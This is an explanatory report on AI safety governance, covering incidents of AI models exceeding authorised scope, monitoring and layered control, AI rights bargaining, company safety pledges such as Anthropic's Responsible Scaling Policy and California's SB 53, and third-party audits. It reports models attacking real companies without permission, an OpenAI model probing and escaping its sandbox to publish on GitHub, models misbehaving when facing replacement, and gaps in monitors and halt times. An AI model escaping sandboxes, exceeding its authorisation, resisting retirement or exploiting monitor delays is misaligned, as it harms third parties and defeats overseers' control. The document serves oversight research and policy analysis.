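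Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it had permission to attack. In re-runs with added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. The model evidently respected authorisation to some extent, but rarely checked whether it had permission. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised its target was real, but this was partly luck, since it carried on in most re-runs.

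Anthropic's testing before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. In Anthropic's later simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time, which is a large improvement but far from a dependable commitment. The problem also appeared outside Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a British government evaluation in which Mythos 5 exceeded the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs.

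Anthropic had trouble finding the incidents in its own records. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three, but the search left out some tests that also had internet access. In August it found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. No human team could read 9.2 million transcripts, so Anthropic depended on one Claude model to report on the conduct of others.

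Anthropic has since added a classifier that, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, blocks an attempt to escape the test environment before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. In trials on the earlier incidents, the new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. A different monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident.

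### How OpenAI combines the two

OpenAI had a milder failure of the same kind with an internal model built to work on its own for long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the model found a faster way to train a small language model in a public contest. OpenAI had told it to post the result only on the company's internal Slack, but the contest's instructions said to publish on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox meant to keep it offline, then published the result on GitHub.

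OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. Although the leak did little harm, OpenAI could not reverse it, even with complete control over its own model.

After this and other incidents, OpenAI paused the model. It trained the model to retain its instructions over long sessions and added a monitor that looks at the whole sequence of actions and can halt the work. A monitor that judges each action separately can miss a series of acceptable steps that leads to an unacceptable result. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged the remaining misses to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

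A post on the blog thezvi argues that a company that works this way, patching the latest problem each time, is "sitting on a time bomb". Each patch may remove the failures people can see and leave those they can't, as direct training did in work by Kutasov and colleagues. However, OpenAI found the problems while only a limited group had access to the model, and stopped using it, though its staff found it useful, until it had better safeguards.

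In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* laid out a more general plan that divides a model's life into research, internal use and release. During research, OpenAI mainly relies on sandboxes. Before and during internal use, it tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely, and after release it adds protection against misuse by customers. This order makes sense because developers know least about a model's values while they are still training it. A released model often needs internet access to be useful, so developers can't contain it as tightly.

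The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes how OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection and automatically stops the work if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research tasks, OpenAI can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The 35 seconds begin only when somebody gives the order, so if the monitor takes ten minutes to detect a problem, the model could have up to ten minutes and 35 seconds to act, which is more than enough time to submit a web form.

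One reason to use several layers of protection is that they are less likely to all fail at once. If good values, a sandbox and a monitor each failed once in 20 times, and failed independently, all three would fail together once in 8,000. Anthropic's cybersecurity tests show that this figure is too optimistic, because layers can depend on the same assumption. The company had switched off its hacking safeguards because it believed the sandbox was closed, so one configuration error left neither in place. The prompts also gave the models false information about where they were, which made misjudgement more likely. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. That documentation would be a good place to identify which layers share an assumption.

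### Bargaining with an AI system

Neither training nor control gives an AI system anything to gain by keeping its side of an agreement. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein (2024) propose to change that. They consider future AI systems that are roughly as capable as people and have goals that people don't share. Under present law, people may switch off such a system or take whatever it produces. They model the result as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does best by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off at peace.

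Salib and Goldstein's remedy is to let AI systems own property, make contracts and sue, as companies can. People and AI systems could then make many small trades, and each side would lose future trades if it attacked the other. They argue for this on grounds of human safety, not the welfare of AI systems. They think a right not to be harmed would do little alone, because it creates no ongoing trade.

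Property gives an AI system something to lose, which is the *L* missing from the deterrence condition, so a breach could stop being worthwhile even when detection is far from certain. This helps only if the system cares about what it owns and expects to exist long enough, in some sense, to use it.

Owning property would also make a badly behaved system more capable. During the PyPI incident, Claude Mythos 5 tried and failed to find a way to pay for a phone number it needed. It found another route, but having its own money would have removed an obstacle. Payment could also reward threats, if a system learned that people offer more to models that seem dangerous. And the peace would last only while each side had something the other wanted, because a system that could take what it needed by force would lose little when the trading stopped.

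The AI system's side of a bargain is hard to trust for other reasons. A model can write "I agree" because its training favours agreeable answers, and this may say little about how it will act later. Even a sincere agreement may not bind its successor, since the developer can retrain the model. Thousands of copies may also run at once, and it isn't clear whether a promise made by one should bind the others.

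Commitments that humans make to AI systems are not much better assured. Courts don't let an AI system sue, so a model could not bring a claim against a company that broke its word. The model also learns about the world largely through training data and prompts that the company controls. Developers regularly test models in invented situations, and Anthropic accidentally gave models false prompts in the cybersecurity tests. A model that received a real offer would therefore have little way to distinguish it from another test. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that such testing is in tension with honesty towards Claude, and hope to find ways for Claude to trust Anthropic "when it counts".

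Anthropic has made one promise that might matter to a model. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview models before retiring them and record any preferences about future models, though it did not promise to act on those preferences. It made these commitments partly for safety, because some models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement.

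Anthropic asks for nothing in return for preserving a model's weights. Preservation affects the other side of the inequality by lowering *g*, the gain from resisting retirement. A model whose weights will survive has less reason to resist. A lower *g* alone doesn't deter a model with nothing to lose, for which any gain is worth an attempt. But if *L* is 2, cutting *g* from 10 to 2 lowers the detection probability that a blocking safeguard needs from 83 to 50 percent.

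Anthropic's public promise not to delete retired models is fairly believable, because storing a model costs very little compared with training one and breaking the promise would embarrass the company. A promise to pay a model a share of its earnings, or to let it refuse retraining, would be far more tempting to break. Even the promise to keep retired models depends on trusting Anthropic, because a retired model can't check whether its weights still exist.

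## AI companies' safety pledges and the laws that enforce them

The public has little way to check an AI company's safety promises, because it can't see how thoroughly the company tests a new model or how well it guards the weights. For several years, the public could rely only on pledges that the companies wrote themselves and could withdraw. Since January 2026, a large developer that breaks its own published safety plan has also risked a fine in California.

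### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to develop ways of identifying AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on what their models can do, study risks to society, and support work on problems such as climate change. Nobody could enforce these commitments, there was no penalty for breaking them, and the White House set up no way to monitor compliance.

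Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence of what the 16 companies had done by the end of 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. For example, the promise about risks to society became four questions about trust and safety teams, safety research, privacy and children. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator and had to quote a source for each score. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

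The companies scored an average of 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple scored lowest with 13. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, while the September group averaged 45.

A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. The researchers used only documents that the companies had published, and gave a zero when they found no adequate evidence. The companies had not promised to publish anything except under the commitment on public reporting.

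This matters most for the security of model weights, where 11 of the 16 companies scored zero and the average was 17 percent. (The paper also gives 22.9 percent, but only 17 fits the scores it reports for individual companies.) Meta and Nvidia were among the 11. These companies may guard their weights badly, or guard them well and disclose nothing, and an outsider can't tell which. Some silence is sensible because a detailed account of the defences would help a thief, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each disclosed enough to earn two of the three points.

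Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, though other companies may have done so privately. Eight companies scored zero on rewards for outsiders who report flaws. Those scores are harder to excuse, because a reward has to be publicized to attract many reports.

Some high scores are just as uninformative. Fourteen companies got full marks for identifying AI-generated audio and images, but many made no models that produce either. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with child protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges specify what evidence would show that a company has kept them.

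### The Seoul commitments

Companies made a more specific promise at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. According to the law firm Freshfields, each agreed to publish a safety framework defining the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks below them. The thresholds were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025. This commitment was also voluntary, and each company chose its own thresholds.

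METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counts sixteen original signatories and four later ones in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, well after the deadline. Its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices.

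Checking whether a company follows its safety framework is much harder than checking whether it has one. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared the twelve frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. The researchers thought low scores might be natural in such a young field, but they were more concerned that many commitments were too vague for anyone to determine whether the company had kept them.

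### What Anthropic promised and what replaced it

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and many companies modelled theirs on it. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

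The policy tied safeguards to capability thresholds. One threshold was the ability to significantly help someone with a basic science degree make and use a biological weapon. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was safely below that threshold, it had to meet a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3. If it couldn't meet them immediately, it could use interim measures that gave the same assurance. If those were also inadequate, it would withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. If a model still in training proved at least as capable as that one, Anthropic would "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" and shown that it was sufficient.

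A footnote qualified all of these commitments by allowing Anthropic to lower its requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the 2023 version allowed this exception only in an "extreme emergency" and that Anthropic broadened it in the second version.

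Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026, and dropped the general promise to pause.

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for more capable models | Required at each threshold, though Anthropic might lower them if a rival lacked them | Current protections stay; many stronger ones become recommendations for the whole industry |
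| If safeguards aren't ready | Interim measures, then withdrawal or a pause in training | A promise to delay highly capable models, but only if Anthropic has a clear lead or all its closest rivals have strong safeguards |
| First threshold for automated AI research | Can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | Can compress two years of AI progress into one |
| Published evidence | Summaries of safety reports when a model is deployed | Risk Reports every three to six months, covering some unreleased models |
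| Notice of a change in the policy | Before the change takes effect | On or before the day it takes effect |

Anthropic mainly argued that catastrophic risk depends on every leading developer. It said that if it paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

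In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) also said that the thresholds had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high, and by the time slower laboratory studies finished, more powerful models were available. Some future safeguards also looked unattainable for one company acting alone. The research organisation RAND had called its highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

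Another problem, according to Williams and Freund, is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive duties. Two weeks before rewriting the policy, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet replace an entry-level researcher, but said it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule this out confidently. Version 3.0 then removed that threshold. Anthropic had published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as promised. Still, it changed its promise to take expensive precautions when they were about to be required, which is when such a promise is most valuable.

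### Whether a pledge its maker can rewrite is a commitment

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always said so. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A reader commented there that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on the blog thezvi, says that many outsiders who follow the subject closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some had stopped giving weight to any AI company's safety pledges.

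The old policy affected what Anthropic did. The company says the policy forced it to develop classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it switched on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic could do this alone and at a reasonable cost.

But Anthropic had also changed the promise before. That same month, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against employees with extensive access to the weights and insiders working for a state. It argued that the dangers in question didn't require this protection. In 2024 it reported finishing a round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying this would avoid rushed work. Each explanation is reasonable, but outsiders relying on the policy had no say in either change.

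Of the four features that make a commitment reliable, difficulty of revision was the policy's weakest. Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body, and neither the public nor a regulator has a vote. The penalty was damage to Anthropic's reputation, which the company evidently considered acceptable. The public could therefore rely on the policy mainly for notice before Anthropic changed its behavior, and much less for the promised pause.

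Williams and Freund nonetheless came to view the change fairly favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and thought it better to withdraw the promise openly than to leave in place one it wouldn't keep. They also valued the Risk Reports, because no other leading company gave such a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed. If they were right to doubt that Anthropic would pause, the public lost little assurance in February 2026, but had had less than it thought for the previous two years.

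The new policy gives outsiders more to read, though Anthropic still largely judges its own progress. Anthropic must bring in an outside reviewer only if a report covers an extremely capable model and omits information important for judging the risk. Later changes have been mixed. In April, version 3.2 let the Trust request outside reviews and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. By July, Anthropic had published its fifth version of the year, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

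### Laws that hold a company to its own plan

California's SB 53 makes it riskier for an AI company to quietly break its safety commitments. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation* (2025), and it took effect in January 2026. According to a PolicyRisk summary, a large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework, and review it every year. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. It also may not make misleading statements about whether it is complying.

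Only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation, according to an analysis for the state legislature. The law also gives the state some independent evidence. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, noted that it requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protects employees who report violations.

Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. A separate analysis for the California Legislature lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Under another amendment, companies give the state confidential summaries of risk assessments for models they use only internally, instead of publishing the assessments.

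New York's RAISE Act and the Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act both call for developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. The EU code explains how companies can meet the AI Act's requirements. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a company that breaks the AI Act up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month.

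Under the deterrence condition, the required detection probability depends heavily on the size of the fine. Suppose a company would gain $10 million by releasing a model before the safeguards in its framework are ready. The authorities would find out only after the release, so the required detection probability is *g*/*L*. With a single $1 million fine, that comes to 10, which is impossible. The original $10 million maximum would have required certain detection. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, a 3 percent fine would be $600 million, so a detection probability of about 2 percent would be enough. A Californian lawsuit could still deter a company if it covered several violations at once, or because being sued would be embarrassing.

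These laws also give companies a reason to promise less. If a company's framework commits it to testing every model for 30 days before release, a prosecutor can check whether it did. If the framework only commits it to testing "appropriately", a violation is much harder to prove. Under SB 53, a company can also replace a promise it no longer wants to keep, provided it publishes the change and a reason. The law therefore punishes a company much more readily for ignoring its plan than for adopting a weak one.

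A company can also keep its more ambitious promises out of the document that the law enforces. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary, and the company meets SB 53 through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Breaking the voluntary policy therefore probably does not in itself violate SB 53, although making a misleading statement about the risks might. However, Anthropic says the framework covers cyberattacks and nuclear threats, neither of which has its own threshold in version 3.0 of the voluntary policy.

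### The first allegation under SB 53

The first public allegation of a breach came about six weeks after the law took effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the allegation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI had released the week before. It was the first model that OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI's own framework required special safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

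OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had explained this reading in the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI believed the model lacked such autonomy, based on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement, but acknowledged it had no definitive way to measure it.

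Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found no ambiguity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. It also doubted the claim about autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI had subpoenaed both groups during its lawsuit with Elon Musk, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. OpenAI said it was looking for conflicts of interest and links to competitors.

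The Midas Project could make its case only because OpenAI had published both the framework and the risk rating. If OpenAI had rated the model lower, outsiders would have had little to compare with the framework. Even with both published, outsiders couldn't determine whether the model had long-range autonomy, because OpenAI ran the tests and chose what to report.

Under SB 53, a court could reject OpenAI's reading of its own framework, but only if the Attorney General sues. Without the law, that reading would have been final in practice. The Attorney General's office told Fortune in February that it was committed to enforcing state law, but would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

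## Third-party audits of AI companies

The argument over GPT-5.3-Codex depended on how long the model could work by itself, and OpenAI held most of the evidence. An outside auditor could have examined that evidence and published a conclusion while keeping the details confidential. Investors already rely on a similar arrangement for company accounts. An accounting firm examines bank statements that investors don't see and signs an opinion on whether the accounts are accurate.

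*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes a similar system for the companies that build the most capable AI models. Auditors would check a company's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already assess AI models and would probably get more work if companies adopted the proposal.

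An audit begins with a claim specific enough to check, such as "this model can't reliably help a novice make a biological weapon." The auditor decides what evidence would support the claim and examines it under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor then drafts a report, and the company can correct factual errors in it. The final report states what the auditor examined, what it concluded and how confident readers should be. The company's board might read the full report while the public gets a redacted version. Outsiders still have to trust the auditor, but the auditor should have less to gain from a favourable answer than the company does.

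An accurate audit of one model can still mislead people about the company. A company might protect its public model well but run an internal version with fewer safeguards and wider permissions. It might loosen a filter a week after the audit ends. Or it might secure its public service but neglect the security of the model's weights, so a thief could copy them and run the model without the safeguards the auditor approved. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine whole companies.

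### Four levels of assurance

The four AI Assurance Levels classify audits by how much the auditor can see and how much it still has to take on trust.

| Level | Duration | Access | Taken on trust | Resistance to deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety classifiers on or off; the model's written reasoning; some internal documents | Most of what the company states about its training, its other models and its procedures | Can't detect intentional concealment |
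| 2: moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals; samples of training logs and computing records; safety documents; staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Catches selective reporting of good results, but not hidden training runs or sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Several years | All models and training data; safety-related internal messages; authority to examine any decision | That the monitoring equipment works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Catches most concealment, but not compromised chips or collusion among several parties |
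| 4: very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Very little | Should catch a well-funded cheat, except one using a completely new technique |

Suppose a company claims that it has not secretly trained a model more powerful than the one it sells. At level 1, the auditor might get only a written statement from the company's staff. At level 2, the auditor could compare that statement with some of the company's computing records, which might expose a careless omission. At level 3, the auditor would track the company's computing continuously, so a large hidden training run would show up as unexplained chip use.

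A company determined to cheat could try to falsify those records too. At level 4, the chips would help produce records that are hard to forge, inspectors would arrive unannounced, and employees could earn a bounty for reporting unexplained computing. Brundage and colleagues think states might eventually need this level to check each other's companies under an agreement.

In January 2026 they described level 1 as "the peak of current practices in AI". They recommended it as the minimum for frontier AI in general, with level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible in their judgment. They thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 late that year if serious investment began soon, but they were unsure of both dates.

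Current audits are therefore better at finding mistakes than deliberate deception. Under the deterrence condition, a level 1 audit adds almost nothing to the chance of catching a company that tries to deceive its auditor, though it may help a great deal with a careless one.

### Two kinds of outside review

Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first level 1 audits. Anthropic had written its own case that the risk was low, and METR read the unredacted report and agreed. The review was useful, but METR was criticising an argument that Anthropic had built from evidence of its own choosing. An auditor that builds its own case has a better chance of finding something the company overlooked or left out.

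METR later reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report about whether Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model could cause a catastrophe by automating research. The *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section* lists some non-public evidence that METR drew from an earlier review, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from a public report, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark each conclusion that depends on non-public evidence, so readers can tell which ones they have to take on METR's word.

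METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, did a different kind of review at OpenAI in August 2026. They investigated AI agents that had taken unauthorised actions against Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits*, which summarises reporting by Reuters, the investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and had access to more than a thousand logs of the agents' actions.

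OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI commented on it. They wrote that they had left out nothing else relevant to their conclusions, apart from exclusions they identified, and they praised the access they got. But a change of emphasis can alter what readers conclude even when every fact remains, and the public can't compare the final text with the draft.

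Six days is very little time to discover an unknown incident, though it may be enough to reconstruct a known one, because investigators then know roughly where to look. Microsoft had the same difficulty with Unit 8200, when its first review missed evidence that its second found.

Reuters reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had been seeking strict editorial restrictions on outside evaluators. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had an established relationship with controlled their own conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text. It said it removed confidential information and let evaluators disclose any substantial changes.

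OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense for a security flaw that an attacker could exploit, but it makes less sense for a finding that the company skipped one of its own tests, since the people who would use the model need to know that before the release.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

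Companies had promised much more access than this. In September 2026, Amodei called for outside evaluators to work permanently inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Altman made a similar pledge on September 12. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations for a pilot: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

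Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, planned to spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, studying how well the company's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Its staff would have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, as well as the models' unedited reasoning, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and OpenAI's safety documents.

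OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part. Transluce can ask for more access during the six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI has the right to request redactions. Transluce will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

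Transluce can't publish any results about OpenAI's internal-only models, so it may learn something important about one and be able to tell only OpenAI. This is a serious limit, because some of the worst known incidents happened before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody besides the company's managers will at least have a chance to act on them.

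Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot, since nobody had forced OpenAI to run it, but thought it fell well short of Altman's pledge.

Apollo Research's pilot was meant to be longer, with six people working at OpenAI for four months. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they would investigate whether training encourages models to undermine the people who control them, whether tests can reveal this behaviour, whether it happens during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

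By early December, OpenAI and Apollo were disagreeing in public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the initial access OpenAI intended to give and that discussions were continuing. Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, judged the access insufficient to assess the claims Apollo was supposed to check.

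It is too early to tell who is right, because Apollo may yet get more access. But the dispute is useful to outsiders even if Apollo's final report contains little. Apollo had insisted on the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Without that right, an auditor that saw very little could report no problems, and readers might assume it had examined everything.

### Who pays the auditor

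An audit is a form of monitoring, but it depends on promises from both the auditor and the company. The auditor promises to keep secrets and to disclose its financial interests. The company promises that its documents are accurate, that the model under test is the one it sells, and that it won't read the auditor's test questions or train a model on them. If the company breaks one of these promises, the auditor may unknowingly sign a false conclusion.

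The auditor can also have a reason to break its promises. In most industries a company chooses its auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm again. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, two companies that collapsed in accounting scandals, as warnings about auditors that depend on a few large clients. Transluce refused payment, but that removes only part of the pressure, because it hopes for a deeper assessment in 2027 and needs OpenAI's permission to do it.

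The best evidence about auditors' incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required heavily polluting plants to hire auditors to measure their emissions three times a year. An auditor could lose its certification for a false report and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the plants chose and paid the auditors, and the regulator rarely checked their work. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, less than a proper audit usually cost, which suggests that auditors skipped some of the readings.

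Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. They randomly chose about half for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
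- A technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke, while repeat measurements put the true figure at 59 percent, according to the research centre J-PAL. Auditors typically reported a figure just under the limit, probably because it attracted less attention than a very low one.

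The new system made auditors about 80 percent less likely to falsely report compliance. Auditors who worked in both systems were also more truthful in the new one, where they had less reason to lie, so better auditors don't explain the improvement.

The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average (about a fifth of the usual variation between readings). The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, and the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. So more honest monitoring changed the plants' behaviour partly because penalties already existed.

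Even a modest rate of repeat checks can strongly deter an auditor who lies often. If each report has an independent 20 percent chance of being checked, an auditor who falsifies ten reports has an 89 percent chance that at least one of them will be checked. However, the experiment can't show how much the checks contributed, because the researchers introduced them together with other changes.

AI regulators could copy much of this. They could charge developers a levy, use it to pay auditors at a fixed rate, assign auditors to developers, and have a second team repeat a random sample of the tests. This would be harder than in Gujarat, where everyone measured the same pollutants with standard instruments, because two honest evaluators can disagree about whether a model is dangerous. Qualified auditors are also scarce, and many experts own shares in the companies they would have to examine. Brundage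 and colleagues suggest barring lead auditors from holding such shares directly, and call for progress by the end of 2026 on new ways to pay auditors.

### Tests that a company can predict

An honest auditor can still get a false result if the company knows what the test will look like. In 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test. The laboratory test followed a published pattern of speeds, so the software could identify it from signals such as the car's speed and steering wheel position. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test but turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

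Official laboratories had correctly measured emissions from Volkswagen's diesel cars, but under conditions that no driver would reproduce. Researchers at West Virginia University tested the cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment and found higher emissions. They published their results in 2014, and Volkswagen offered other explanations for more than a year. It admitted using software to lower emissions during tests only after regulators used their control over sales, making clear that they wouldn't approve its 2016 diesel models without a proper answer.

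An AI company could cheat in a similar way by giving auditors a more cautious model than its customers get. At level 2, auditors would look for this by comparing statistical patterns in the two models' answers. They could also secretly open ordinary customer accounts and repeat some tests there. Brundage and colleagues suggest adding distinctive data to the test questions to discourage companies from training on them. This data would help auditors detect later whether a model had learned from the questions.

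An AI model might recognise a test even if the company is entirely honest. Hiding the auditor's identity doesn't help much if the task looks artificial. Auditors would do better to look at how the model behaved when employees used it for real work, as Apollo planned to do at OpenAI. That requires much more intrusive access than a customer account.

### Companies' objections

Companies object to audits mainly because outsiders could leak trade secrets or model weights. The worry is reasonable, since thieves have already stolen research from at least two frontier AI companies, according to Brundage and colleagues. An auditor with copies of several companies' secrets would be an attractive target for theft, and one that works for competing developers might unintentionally pass ideas between them.

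Auditors can reduce this risk by working at the company's offices on its devices, and by splitting sensitive material so that no one sees all of it. Companies already let outsiders examine their secrets under similar conditions before a merger. Researchers are also trying to avoid exposing the material at all. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers on how to produce trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to their weights. Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute have tested software that protects both the company's model and the evaluator's questions, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

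Some security measures make an audit less independent. The talks that Reuters described included proposals for employees to monitor the evaluators' work. Monitoring may stop an evaluator from copying a file, but it also shows the company which files interest the evaluator, and a company with something to hide could use that as a warning. Ideally, the company would control what evaluators take out without watching which tests they run.

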